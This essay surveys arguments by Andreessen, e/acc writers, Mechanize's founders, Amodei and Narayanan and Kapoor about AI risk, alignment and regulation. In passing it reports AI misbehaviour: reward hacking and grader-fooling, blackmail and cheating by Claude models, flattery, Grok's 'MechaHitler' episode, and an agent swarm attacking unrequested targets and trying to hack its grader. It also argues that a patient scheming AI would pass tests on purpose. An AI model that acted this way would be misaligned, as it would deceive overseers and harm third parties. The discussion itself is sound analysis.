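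Andreessen answers the fear of extinction by defining AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He argues that it isn't alive, so it has no goals and can't want to kill anybody. He calls the opposite view a category error and says that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. But safety depends on whether a system reliably steers events towards some result, which his definition doesn't settle. A chess program, for example, isn't alive but still plays towards a win. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen's description of AI changes with his argument, since he calls the AI tutor in the opening pages "infinitely compassionate".

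In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen gave a stronger version. He said that animals evolved by fighting to survive, whereas engineers build an AI as a tool, so it has no inherited drive to conquer. This is a causal claim that evidence could support or undermine. It resembles Pope's objection to the evolution analogy, but Pope explained what training does instead. Andreessen says an AI has only what people design into it, but training can produce behaviour that nobody designed.

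Thompson brought up the paperclip problem, a thought experiment about an AI that converts the whole world into paperclips. Andreessen replied that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would be too clever to care only about paperclips. Thompson asked whether Andreessen was separating intelligence from motivation in a similar way by imagining an AI with superhuman intelligence and no will. Andreessen didn't really answer this, but he pointed out that chatbots are already very good at moral reasoning. Someone can reason well about morality without acting on it, as some con artists do. Pope at least tried to explain how an AI that learns values would come to adopt them, which Andreessen doesn't.

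The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agreed with much of the essay, but thought Andreessen had offered aphorisms instead of arguments about misalignment. The scientists who built the Chernobyl reactor didn't want it to melt down, he wrote, and AI could become more powerful than any human. People can therefore build and own a machine without being able to control it. A defender of Andreessen could fairly reply that reactors were real and that nobody in 2023 had seen a superhuman AI with aims of its own, but this is a much weaker claim than that an AI can't have aims.

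Andreessen's best argument is about jobs, and even Jacobs praises him for addressing the question. When machines make goods more cheaply, prices fall and customers have money left over. They spend it on other things, which somebody has to make. Economists call the belief in a fixed amount of work the lump of labour fallacy. Andreessen then considers an AI that can do all human work, and expects jobs and wages to grow even faster. That doesn't follow just because the amount of work isn't fixed. If an AI can do an hour of your work for 10 cents, and there are enough AIs to meet demand, an employer has no reason to pay you more than 10 cents unless customers prefer a human. Goods would be very cheap, but your wages might still not cover the rent.

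### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

To explain why people want to regulate AI, Andreessen borrows economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made fortunes because the ban removed their legal competitors. In AI, Andreessen says, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe the technology is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that protect them from start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now much larger.

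This historical analogy is a useful warning for anyone drafting a law on AI, but one example doesn't show that bootleggers usually win, and the banks might have grown without the act. The analogy is also about who gains from a rule, and a rule against a real danger can still enrich the wrong people. Andreessen accepts this, writing that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

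Andreessen adds that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and promises to judge their arguments on the merits. He then decides to question the pessimists' motives after all, because he considers their position so extreme and unscientific, with no testable hypothesis. Thompson made the same demand for a testable hypothesis of Andreessen. Andreessen says that some pessimists exaggerate the danger to make their own work seem important, and that others earn a living as "doomers". He also says that universities pay some people to attack AI, and gives links as examples. Jacobs followed one and reports that it leads to a Stanford project that found many benefits as well as some reasons for concern.

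Finally, Andreessen calls the movement a cult. As evidence, he quotes a Wikipedia passage on millenarianism, the belief that a great transformation will soon remake society, and inserts references to AI in square brackets. The passage also fits his own essay fairly well, since he expects AI to transform everything, "if we let it". The comparison doesn't show which prediction is right, because a group can behave like a cult and still be correct about a technical question.

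Andreessen accepts one of the usual fears, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. But he considers a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk. He therefore wants American companies, large and small, to build as fast and aggressively as they can, open-source developers to face no regulatory barriers, and governments to help the West dominate the field.

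Andreessen himself weakened the argument about China. Thompson asked whether supporting open-source models conflicted with competing against China. Andreessen replied that Chinese espionage was so good that China probably got nightly updates from the American labs anyway. If so, an American company that speeds up also speeds up its Chinese rivals, and better security would do more than haste to keep an American lead. Patel also objected that much of the harm from a Chinese lead would come from China ignoring alignment. An American company that ignored alignment to win would bring the same harm.

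### The creed and its enemies

In October, Andreessen (2023) gave up the ordinary essay form in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Jones (2023) described it in Fortune as a text of about 5,200 words in 15 parts, with line breaks like those of a poem. Andreessen opens with "We are being lied to" and uses "We believe" more than a hundred times. In place of notes, he lists 56 "patron saints" for readers to study, including Beff Jezos, bayeslord, the economist William Nordhaus, and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel.

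A reader could check some of these beliefs. Andreessen cites Nordhaus for an estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its economic value. Other beliefs go further than the economics behind them, such as Andreessen's claim that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage means that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. This gives people a reason to trade, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will earn enough from trading to live on.

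The most serious claim in Andreessen's manifesto is that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as causes of death that AI can fix. But he doesn't estimate how many deaths AI would prevent each year, how long a particular restriction would delay this, or how many deaths faster AI would cause, and he would need all three estimates to support the claim.

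About 60 million people die each year. If AI would end death entirely, a pause that delayed this by one year would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of a population of 8 billion. That is the upper limit, and the pause would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a million deaths a year, a reduction of just over 0.0125 points would be enough. This doesn't prove that a pause is a good idea. Belrose thinks it would raise the risk, and anyone who puts the total risk at 1% would need a pause to remove more than three-quarters of it if AI would end death. But Andreessen can't know that every delay causes more deaths than it prevents until he has compared the two.

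Andreessen also needs an argument for the word "murder". Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them, and he would have to explain why that distinction doesn't matter here. If it doesn't, a company that releases a dangerous AI too early could also be a murderer.

Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, though he later says that people who hold the bad ideas suffer from resentment, bitterness and rage. He describes a six-decade campaign of demoralisation under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". 404 Media called this a straw man, on the grounds that most reasonable people like technology. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, calls himself a techno-optimist in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*. He thinks optimists should work to reduce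 the risks and shouldn't treat people who recognise them as the enemy.

### What the accelerationists get right

Andreessen's best historical argument is that people have often panicked about technologies that turned out well, such as electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He recommends Pessimists Archive, which collects such alarms, and concedes that a panic can contain a legitimate concern. This record is a good reason to be sceptical of the next alarm, but Jacobs asks where the archive includes warnings that proved correct. Without them, nobody can work out how often alarms are false. Even if 99 in 100 alarms were false, that would leave a risk of 1%, the same as Pope and Belrose's estimate.

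Delay also harms people, and the accelerationists are right that this harm is easy to overlook. Nuclear power is their best example. President Nixon wanted the United States to build 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and Andreessen blames the precautionary principle (the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe) for stopping such plans. Thompson agrees, and thinks nuclear plants have a very good safety record compared with the harm done by pollution from other power stations. If they are right, caution caused many deaths from air pollution that nobody blamed on caution. That is a good reason to consider the harm that delay could do in AI too.

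Their fear of rule by a few is stronger still. Andreessen writes that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he doesn't want a small group of officials and activists to decide what it may say. Beff Jezos and bayeslord add that a centrally run system fails badly when its leaders are corrupt. By 2024 Verdon was promoting decentralisation, and Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) discusses a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the American right to bear arms. Pope's essay on centralisation shows that someone can share this fear without joining e/acc.

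But this is mainly an argument about who should control AI, and it supports speed only if speed spreads control more widely. A company that outpaces all its rivals would also put a few people in charge.

Verdon was still defending speed in 2026. He debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in a podcast that a16z posted in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon represented e/acc, which favours advancing AI as quickly as possible, and Buterin represented d/acc, which favours more careful acceleration to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. They discussed whether people can steer AI progress, and how open source and decentralisation affect who benefits. This debate is more useful than the one about entropy, because Buterin treats concentrated power as a reason for care.

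Andreessen also became more measured about the pace of change. In October 2023 he believed an "intelligence takeoff" was about to begin. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he says the world is messy and has 8 billion people in it, so change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect. He still thinks the long-term effects will be overwhelmingly positive.

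### Can a manifesto be guilty of blending?

The October manifesto is openly advocacy, and nobody who reads its repeated "We believe" will mistake it for research. But it mixes very different kinds of statements. Andreessen uses the same phrase to introduce standard economics, a forecast that the world can hold 50 billion people, a love of adventure and the accusation of murder, so readers can't tell which statements he could defend with evidence.

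The manifesto form encourages this. e-flux (2025) links an earlier wave of accelerationist manifestos to a wish to say and do things after years of obscure theory, but adds that such brief, aggressive texts could leave a lot to the reader. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) objects that the manifesto's absolutist style discourages disagreement and fact-checking. Andreessen also mislabels some of his values. He says that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy and that he is not a utopian, but he attacks socialism and basic income and promises to make everyone rich. Meyer's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023) rejects both claims.

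Andreessen has less of an excuse in the June essay, because he did not call it a manifesto, although Guzman (2023) did in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. He accuses his opponents of being unscientific, so readers can reasonably expect evidence from him. To his credit, he puts his demands in a separate section near the end, so readers are unlikely to mistake them for findings. But earlier in the essay, he makes the mistake of using a definition of AI to answer a question about how AI will behave.

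The e/acc notes mix science and preference most thoroughly, although Beff Jezos and bayeslord admit that they wrote them quickly and openly describe e/acc as a matter of "having faith". They want civilisation to grow, as many people do, but they present this value as a consequence of thermodynamics. A reader who doesn't know the physics can't tell which claims follow from it and which express a preference.

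## What changes when the optimist sells AI?

Andreessen invests in AI companies. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a start-up that supplies such companies, and in November 2025 they published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on its website. The essay attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is more carefully argued than Andreessen's essays, so it is a good case for asking how much a writer's business interests should count against an argument.

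Mechanize makes reinforcement-learning environments and sells them to the leading AI labs. Each environment simulates a piece of office work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature to an application, and grades the model's result. The labs use these grades as rewards in training, so the model gets better at that kind of work. Mechanize is starting with software engineering, but its long-term goal is to enable the automation of "all valuable work in the economy".

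In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year and said they wanted to realise their vision as soon as possible. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress (The Decoder, *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*). When Besiroglu announced the company, Holly Elmore, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a traitor (Fortune). A year later investors valued Mechanize at $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*.

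The essay discloses part of this. It opens with "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world", so readers can tell that the founders aren't neutral academics. But it never explains what the work is or who pays for it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban developing superintelligence until somebody has solved alignment, and such a ban could stop much of the training that Mechanize's customers do. The company's home page describes the business plainly, but readers of the essay have to look for it there.

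### Fine control and coarse grades

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the evolution analogy to argue that developers won't get the motives they train for. The founders reject the analogy, as Pope did, but they put more weight on how finely each process can control a mind. Natural selection can change only the genome, while gradient descent can change every weight in a network.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so even at one bit per connection it would hold about 16,000 times as much information as the genome. The founders conclude that gradient descent is more like learning in a human brain than like evolution. They write, "You do get what you train for," and give the example of a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, and who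 will very probably come to agree.

S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay line by line, points out that people who grow up in cultures that condemn extramarital sex still have it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects on more technical grounds that developers adjust all those weights through a simple loss function and a standard update rule, both of which would easily fit into DNA. The commenter adds that in practice developers choose loss functions "on vibes" and see what works, so evolution may have finer control.

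The founders count the numbers that training can change, while the commenter counts the detail in the developers' instructions. The commenter's count seems more relevant to whether models end up with the motives developers want, but it leaves out the training data, which developers also choose and which contains far more detail than any loss function. That is a good reason to think the founders are partly right about models trained on a lot of human text.

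It helps them less with the kind of training they sell. A model in a reinforcement-learning environment may take many steps before it gets a grade, and if it fools the grader, it gets the same grade as if it had done the work. Another commenter on the forum recalls a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to collect rewards by riding in circles near the starting point instead of reaching the goal. The founders list this problem, known as reward hacking, among the most plausible future risks from AI, but don't explain how it fits with their confidence in fine control.

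### Human faults or alien ones

An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of "alien drives". They include blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flattery by ChatGPT, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The founders answer that people do all these things, and that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

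This is a good reply to the list, since cheating and flattery are hardly signs of an alien mind. S.K. has a better example in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also quotes the instruction that allegedly caused Grok's behaviour, which only told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Almost no human would respond to that by playing Hitler. The founders also argue that strange behaviour under jailbreaks reveals little about superintelligent AI, because nobody has reason to expect such an AI to face deliberately hostile inputs. If S.K. is right that an xAI employee wrote the instruction, the episode weakens that argument too, because Grok was responding to a clumsy instruction from its own developer.

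The word "alien" may not matter much. One forum commenter called it a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, for ordinary selfish reasons. A defender of the essay replied that this is a different argument from the book's and needs a separate answer. That's fair, since the founders had set out to answer the book.

But the founders also use the human comparison to reassure. They argue that if we would accept superintelligent humans, we should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. S.K. replies that one brilliant human could not destroy everyone else and rebuild civilisation alone. Many humans would have to agree on a plan and work together, and AIs might be much better at that. We can live alongside humans with ordinary motives partly because none of them can overpower all the rest.

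### What weak AIs can teach

Engineers made cars and planes safer by building them, seeing what went wrong and improving the next version. The founders say AI developers have done the same, and that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone finding a grand solution to alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will fail when it matters most. They argue that people can correct an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, but once it is strong enough, the safety methods have to work the first time. The founders doubt that the line is so sharp. They say that nobody can simply switch Microsoft off, but it can't wipe out humanity either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can still notice failures and correct them.

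In the most important reply, S.K. argues that no existing AI can survive without people or take over from them, so even an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. S.K. adds that the best models can probably tell when somebody is testing them. The founders treat the scarcity of AIs caught plotting against us as direct evidence against the book, but we would also catch few AIs plotting if they were waiting for a better chance.

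Repeated trials can expose a reckless AI but not a patient one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a lab's new AI is honest, a 5% chance that it is reckless and would grab at power even when sure to fail, and a 5% chance that it is patient and would act only when sure to win. In each trial, the reckless AI has a 1% chance of giving itself away. Its chance of getting through 1,000 trials is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so if nothing goes wrong in 1,000 trials, the lab can practically rule it out. The patient AI would pass all of them. The chance that the AI is dangerous therefore falls from 10% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and a million more trials would hardly change it.

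The founders' middle range is a reasonable answer to this. An AI would have to judge its chances very well, and so would its predecessors, because one that acted too early would warn everybody. That is a reason to put the patient AI's share well below 5%. But it is a forecast about how AIs will behave in situations that none of them had faced. The founders complain that the book makes no testable predictions, yet they don't say what would prove their own forecast wrong.

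Gradual progress also doesn't remove the danger of passing the point of no return without noticing. One commenter compared AI with early humans, who were cleverer than other animals long before they dominated them, and argued that nobody should expect to know in advance where that point is. S.K. instead cites *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which a company improves its AI version by version and misses the moment when the AI stops being loyal. The story shows that such a failure is conceivable, but it isn't evidence that one is likely, and the founders are right to object when pessimists use fiction as if it were.

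The optimists offer a comparison: if a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, it would be foolish to suspect a plot to poison everyone without specific evidence. But that is because we know a great deal about colleagues. People have shared food for thousands of years, and poisonings are rare enough to make the news. We have no similar record for AIs that are more capable than humans.

### Whose salary counts?

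Much of the discussion on the forum was about money. Nick Laing, a commenter, found the arguments reasonable but could not read them in good faith, because the company's business is to speed up AI. Another commenter replied that the same suspicion applies to the other side. This commenter said MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and no one else in the thread disputed the figures. Donors would probably stop giving if the two men said the risk of extinction was tiny. They also have a book to sell and reputations that depend on the danger being real.

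Defenders of MIRI pointed out that Soares used to be a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could easily earn more in industry. Yudkowsky added that he had received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, not through MIRI, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. One of Mechanize's founders accepted that he stood to profit far more than Yudkowsky. But he had argued publicly against claims about AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company, and he thought that people's social groups influence their views more than money does. Someone replied that this makes deliberate deception unlikely, but not motivated reasoning, which is mostly self-deception.

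None of this is evidence about whether gradient descent controls motives better than evolution did. A writer's financial interest matters most where readers have to take the writer's word for something. If a company founder would say that the risk was low whatever he privately believed, his saying so gives readers no reason to change their estimate of the risk in either direction. Someone who treats his interest as a refutation is mistakenly counting worthless testimony as evidence for the opposite view.

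When readers can check an argument, they don't have to trust the person making it. Anyone can find out that the genome contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, and this would be true even if Mechanize's whole income depended on it. But the founders' confidence that people will notice problems in time is a judgement with little data behind it, so wishful thinking could easily affect it, just as it could affect a pessimist's confidence that they won't.

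Interests can also influence which opponent a writer picks. The founders admit that no single text speaks for everyone who worries about AI, but they answer one of the most extreme books and then discuss what should guide public policy. A commenter who was largely convinced by the case for doom wished the founders had looked for the best version of that case. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks that justifies strict rules will find little in the essay that addresses their view.

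### Two chief executives

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, both sell AI models. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. The essay describes what happens if things go well, and he says he is setting the risks aside. He also warns that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), Altman wrote that the takeoff had begun. He expected AIs that could produce new insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. He says alignment should be solved first but hardly discusses how.

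Neither essay argues that alignment is easy, so neither can really be accused of presenting a guess about safety as a finding. But both men have a lot to gain if people believe their forecasts. Their companies are preparing share offerings that should be among the largest ever, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Investors will pay more for a company if they expect its product to cure most diseases.

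In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) repeats his hopes for medicine and then gives two reasons. The first was that AI had started to help build its own successors and, since about that summer, had been advancing much faster. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

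Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside each leading company with the access of an employee, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. He also proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He doesn't want to halt training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel that November, proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei still opens with AI's great potential and asserts it more than he argues for it.

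Amodei also says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Belrose had made a similar argument against a pause, saying that safety researchers needed stronger models. Amodei thinks those models have now arrived, so in 2026 the same reasoning leads him to favor slowing down, and he thinks an extra year or two would be well worth having.

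*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators with the same kind of access. He did not commit OpenAI to the rest of the plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also distinguishes agreeing with the idea from endorsing the whole plan.

Some people dismiss a chief executive's warnings about AI as marketing, just as they do his praise. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists "marketing ploy" before a share offering among the readings of Amodei's essay, though he prefers to take it at face value. Quartz had already called an earlier warning by Amodei a positioning statement. But if praise and warnings are both advertising, a chief executive's commercial interest can't help you tell a sincere essay from an insincere one.

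Asking who gains from each proposal is more useful. Evaluators inside Anthropic could embarrass the company, so offering them is some evidence of sincerity. Proposing a limit that binds all the leading companies at once is weaker evidence. Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage, and a company near the front may well benefit from a rule that makes it harder to overtake, which would make it a bootlegger in Andreessen's sense. That possibility is a good reason to look closely at who would set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary.

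### From essays to elections

Andreessen has moved from writing essays to paying for election campaigns. Reuters found in federal records that he, his business partner Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

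Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and is spending millions to influence at least 48 races for Congress. An affiliated organisation advertises for a national standard in place of separate state laws. The group's spokesman says it wants a strong and responsible national framework. Voters need to know which constraints the group considers undue, and they can't learn that from the slogan, since nobody favours undue constraints.

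Brockman has said that being in favour of AI doesn't mean being against regulation. In an interview with WIRED, relayed by Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, he described his giving as support for politicians who back AI even though it isn't popular. He and his wife had pledged a second $25 million to Leading the Future for 2026 but backed out in September. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that he called the group a "distraction" at OpenAI. Common Dreams' *Stand With the People* quotes more of his internal message, saying the group "keeps reflecting on the company". These remarks explain why he stopped paying but don't suggest that he had changed his mind about regulation.

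Critics see a contradiction, because Brockman also signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement, which promises independent auditors. Charlie Blaettler, who works for a rival political group, told Reuters that some industry leaders voice support for regulation without acting on it. Brockman's position could be consistent, since a person can prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. But if Congress blocked the state laws and passed nothing in their place, companies would have fewer rules.

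The worried side also spends money on politics. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that would override state AI rules. According to Common Dreams, The New York Times calculated that Public First Action and Leading the Future had together spent $52.6 million on seats unlikely to change parties.

Readers have much less to examine in campaign money than in an essay. Mechanize's founder could reasonably say that one more blog post would hardly affect his wealth. A donor who spends $25 million on elections can't easily say the same, because the money is meant to change who makes the laws. The Times found that candidates supported by the big AI groups have almost always won. It also found that the groups often backed front-runners, so many of those candidates might have won anyway.

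## Which optimist essays keep findings and recommendations apart?

Some optimists tell readers which claims in their essays are findings and which are guesses. The best-known example is "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, wrote it as an alternative to both utopian and dystopian views of AI. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep AI under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects will take decades to arrive. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

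Narayanan and Kapoor say at the outset that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. Using one slogan for all three invites confusion, but they put most of their policy recommendations in the last of the essay's four parts. They also say that they are describing the median outcome, haven't tried to estimate probabilities, and leave out military AI. They describe the essay as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and don't answer counter-arguments point by point. Readers therefore know what to expect, but the essay does badly on question 3 of the six-question test, whether an author answers the strongest opposing argument.

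### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on distinguishing four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new habits, laws and ways of running a company. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives the example of a language model that becomes a code editor, which individuals then use to make simple apps. An invention can arrive suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that most benefits and harms come when people use AI, and that people and institutions change slowly.

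Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier research they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked inputs, and none uses transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. They think safety is a major reason for this. They cite a tool that the health-records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing its predictions partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

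Outside such fields, they cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The study put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points, or 25% for each hour of use (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125). A tool that makes work 25% more productive can therefore have little effect on the economy if people use it for few hours. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

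Readers can check all of this, and it is good evidence that hospitals, courts and factories change slowly. The claim that AI will follow the same pattern is a forecast, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit they assume unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

### Control without alignment

Pope and Belrose are optimistic because they think developers can give an AI the right values, while Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic because they think safety depends much less on an AI's values. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable, but they think a capable AI can cause a catastrophe only if it also has power over the world. Alignment researchers mostly try to ensure that a powerful AI won't use its power against people, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting that much power. They recommend audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically,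 and "least privilege", a security rule that gives each system only the access it needs for its task.

The approach works well against misuse. A model can't distinguish a user who wants a persuasive email for marketing from one who wants it for fraud, so training it to refuse won't help much. Spam filters and browser warnings will help, regardless of who wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle it. They answer the paperclip problem by imagining a robot that has to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is a good answer to the fear of an over-literal machine, but it's much weaker against scheming, because a scheming AI would pass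 the early tests on purpose. They call deception "a mere engineering problem" and expect that AI tools and access to a model's internals will help people detect it. They may be right, but they offer far less evidence for this than for slow adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor later made this difference easier to see in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They explain that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and says he is glad that people research them.

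### Policies that survive a wrong forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to aim for resilience, which means preparing society so that accidents, attacks and sudden advances do less harm. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. If only a few companies were allowed to supply models, a flaw in one model could also expose every product that depends on it.

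Most usefully, they sort policies by what would happen if their own view of AI were wrong. The table summarises their judgements.

| Policy | If AI is normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Open models, more competition, several regulators | Helps | May make AI harder to control |
| Licences to build AI, export controls, bans on open models | Concentrates power and weakens resilience | May help to contain it |

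They call policies such as incident reports "no regret", and hope people who disagree about the future can agree on them. They admit that open models could be a mistake if superintelligence is coming, and recommend them only cautiously, with a readiness to change course. But nobody can recall an open model after other people have copied it, so a change of course would come too late for models already released. Because they sort their policies this way, a reader can see that their support for openness depends heavily on their forecast, while their support for incident reports doesn't.

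Someone can also accept their policies for other reasons. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens says they are deeply wrong to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. She still says their policy conclusions may be correct, because the West must not slow down its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

### The fastest adopters

The strongest published objection is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, some of whose members wrote *AI 2027*. They argue that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, and cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to buy anything. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year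 earlier. The figures are so far apart that the two surveys probably measured different habits, and neither figure measures how often doctors followed the advice.

AI companies are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and have a strong incentive to use them to build better ones. AI Futures Project expects this to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Evidence about hospitals doesn't bear on how fast that could happen inside a lab. The project also expects superintelligent AI to overcome obstacles outside the lab, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. That is speculation too, but Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change is most likely to fail at AI companies.

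The project also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI catastrophe with nuclear war, but skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of death from nuclear war have also differed by a factor of ten. The project compares their position to that of people who thought in early 2020 that a COVID pandemic required too many unproven assumptions to worry about. The example shows that being very uncertain is no reason to act as if you were safe, though a single case can't show how often speculative warnings come true.

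Narayanan and Kapoor argued that recursive self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. They also wrote that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale".

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide also makes their thesis harder to test. They call it "almost tautological" and say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it, because the thesis is about the effects of AI and doesn't depend on how fast the technology improves. AI Futures Project couldn't get them to commit to a timeline. But in the original essay they do make two predictions that could fail. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading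 people to act against their own interests.

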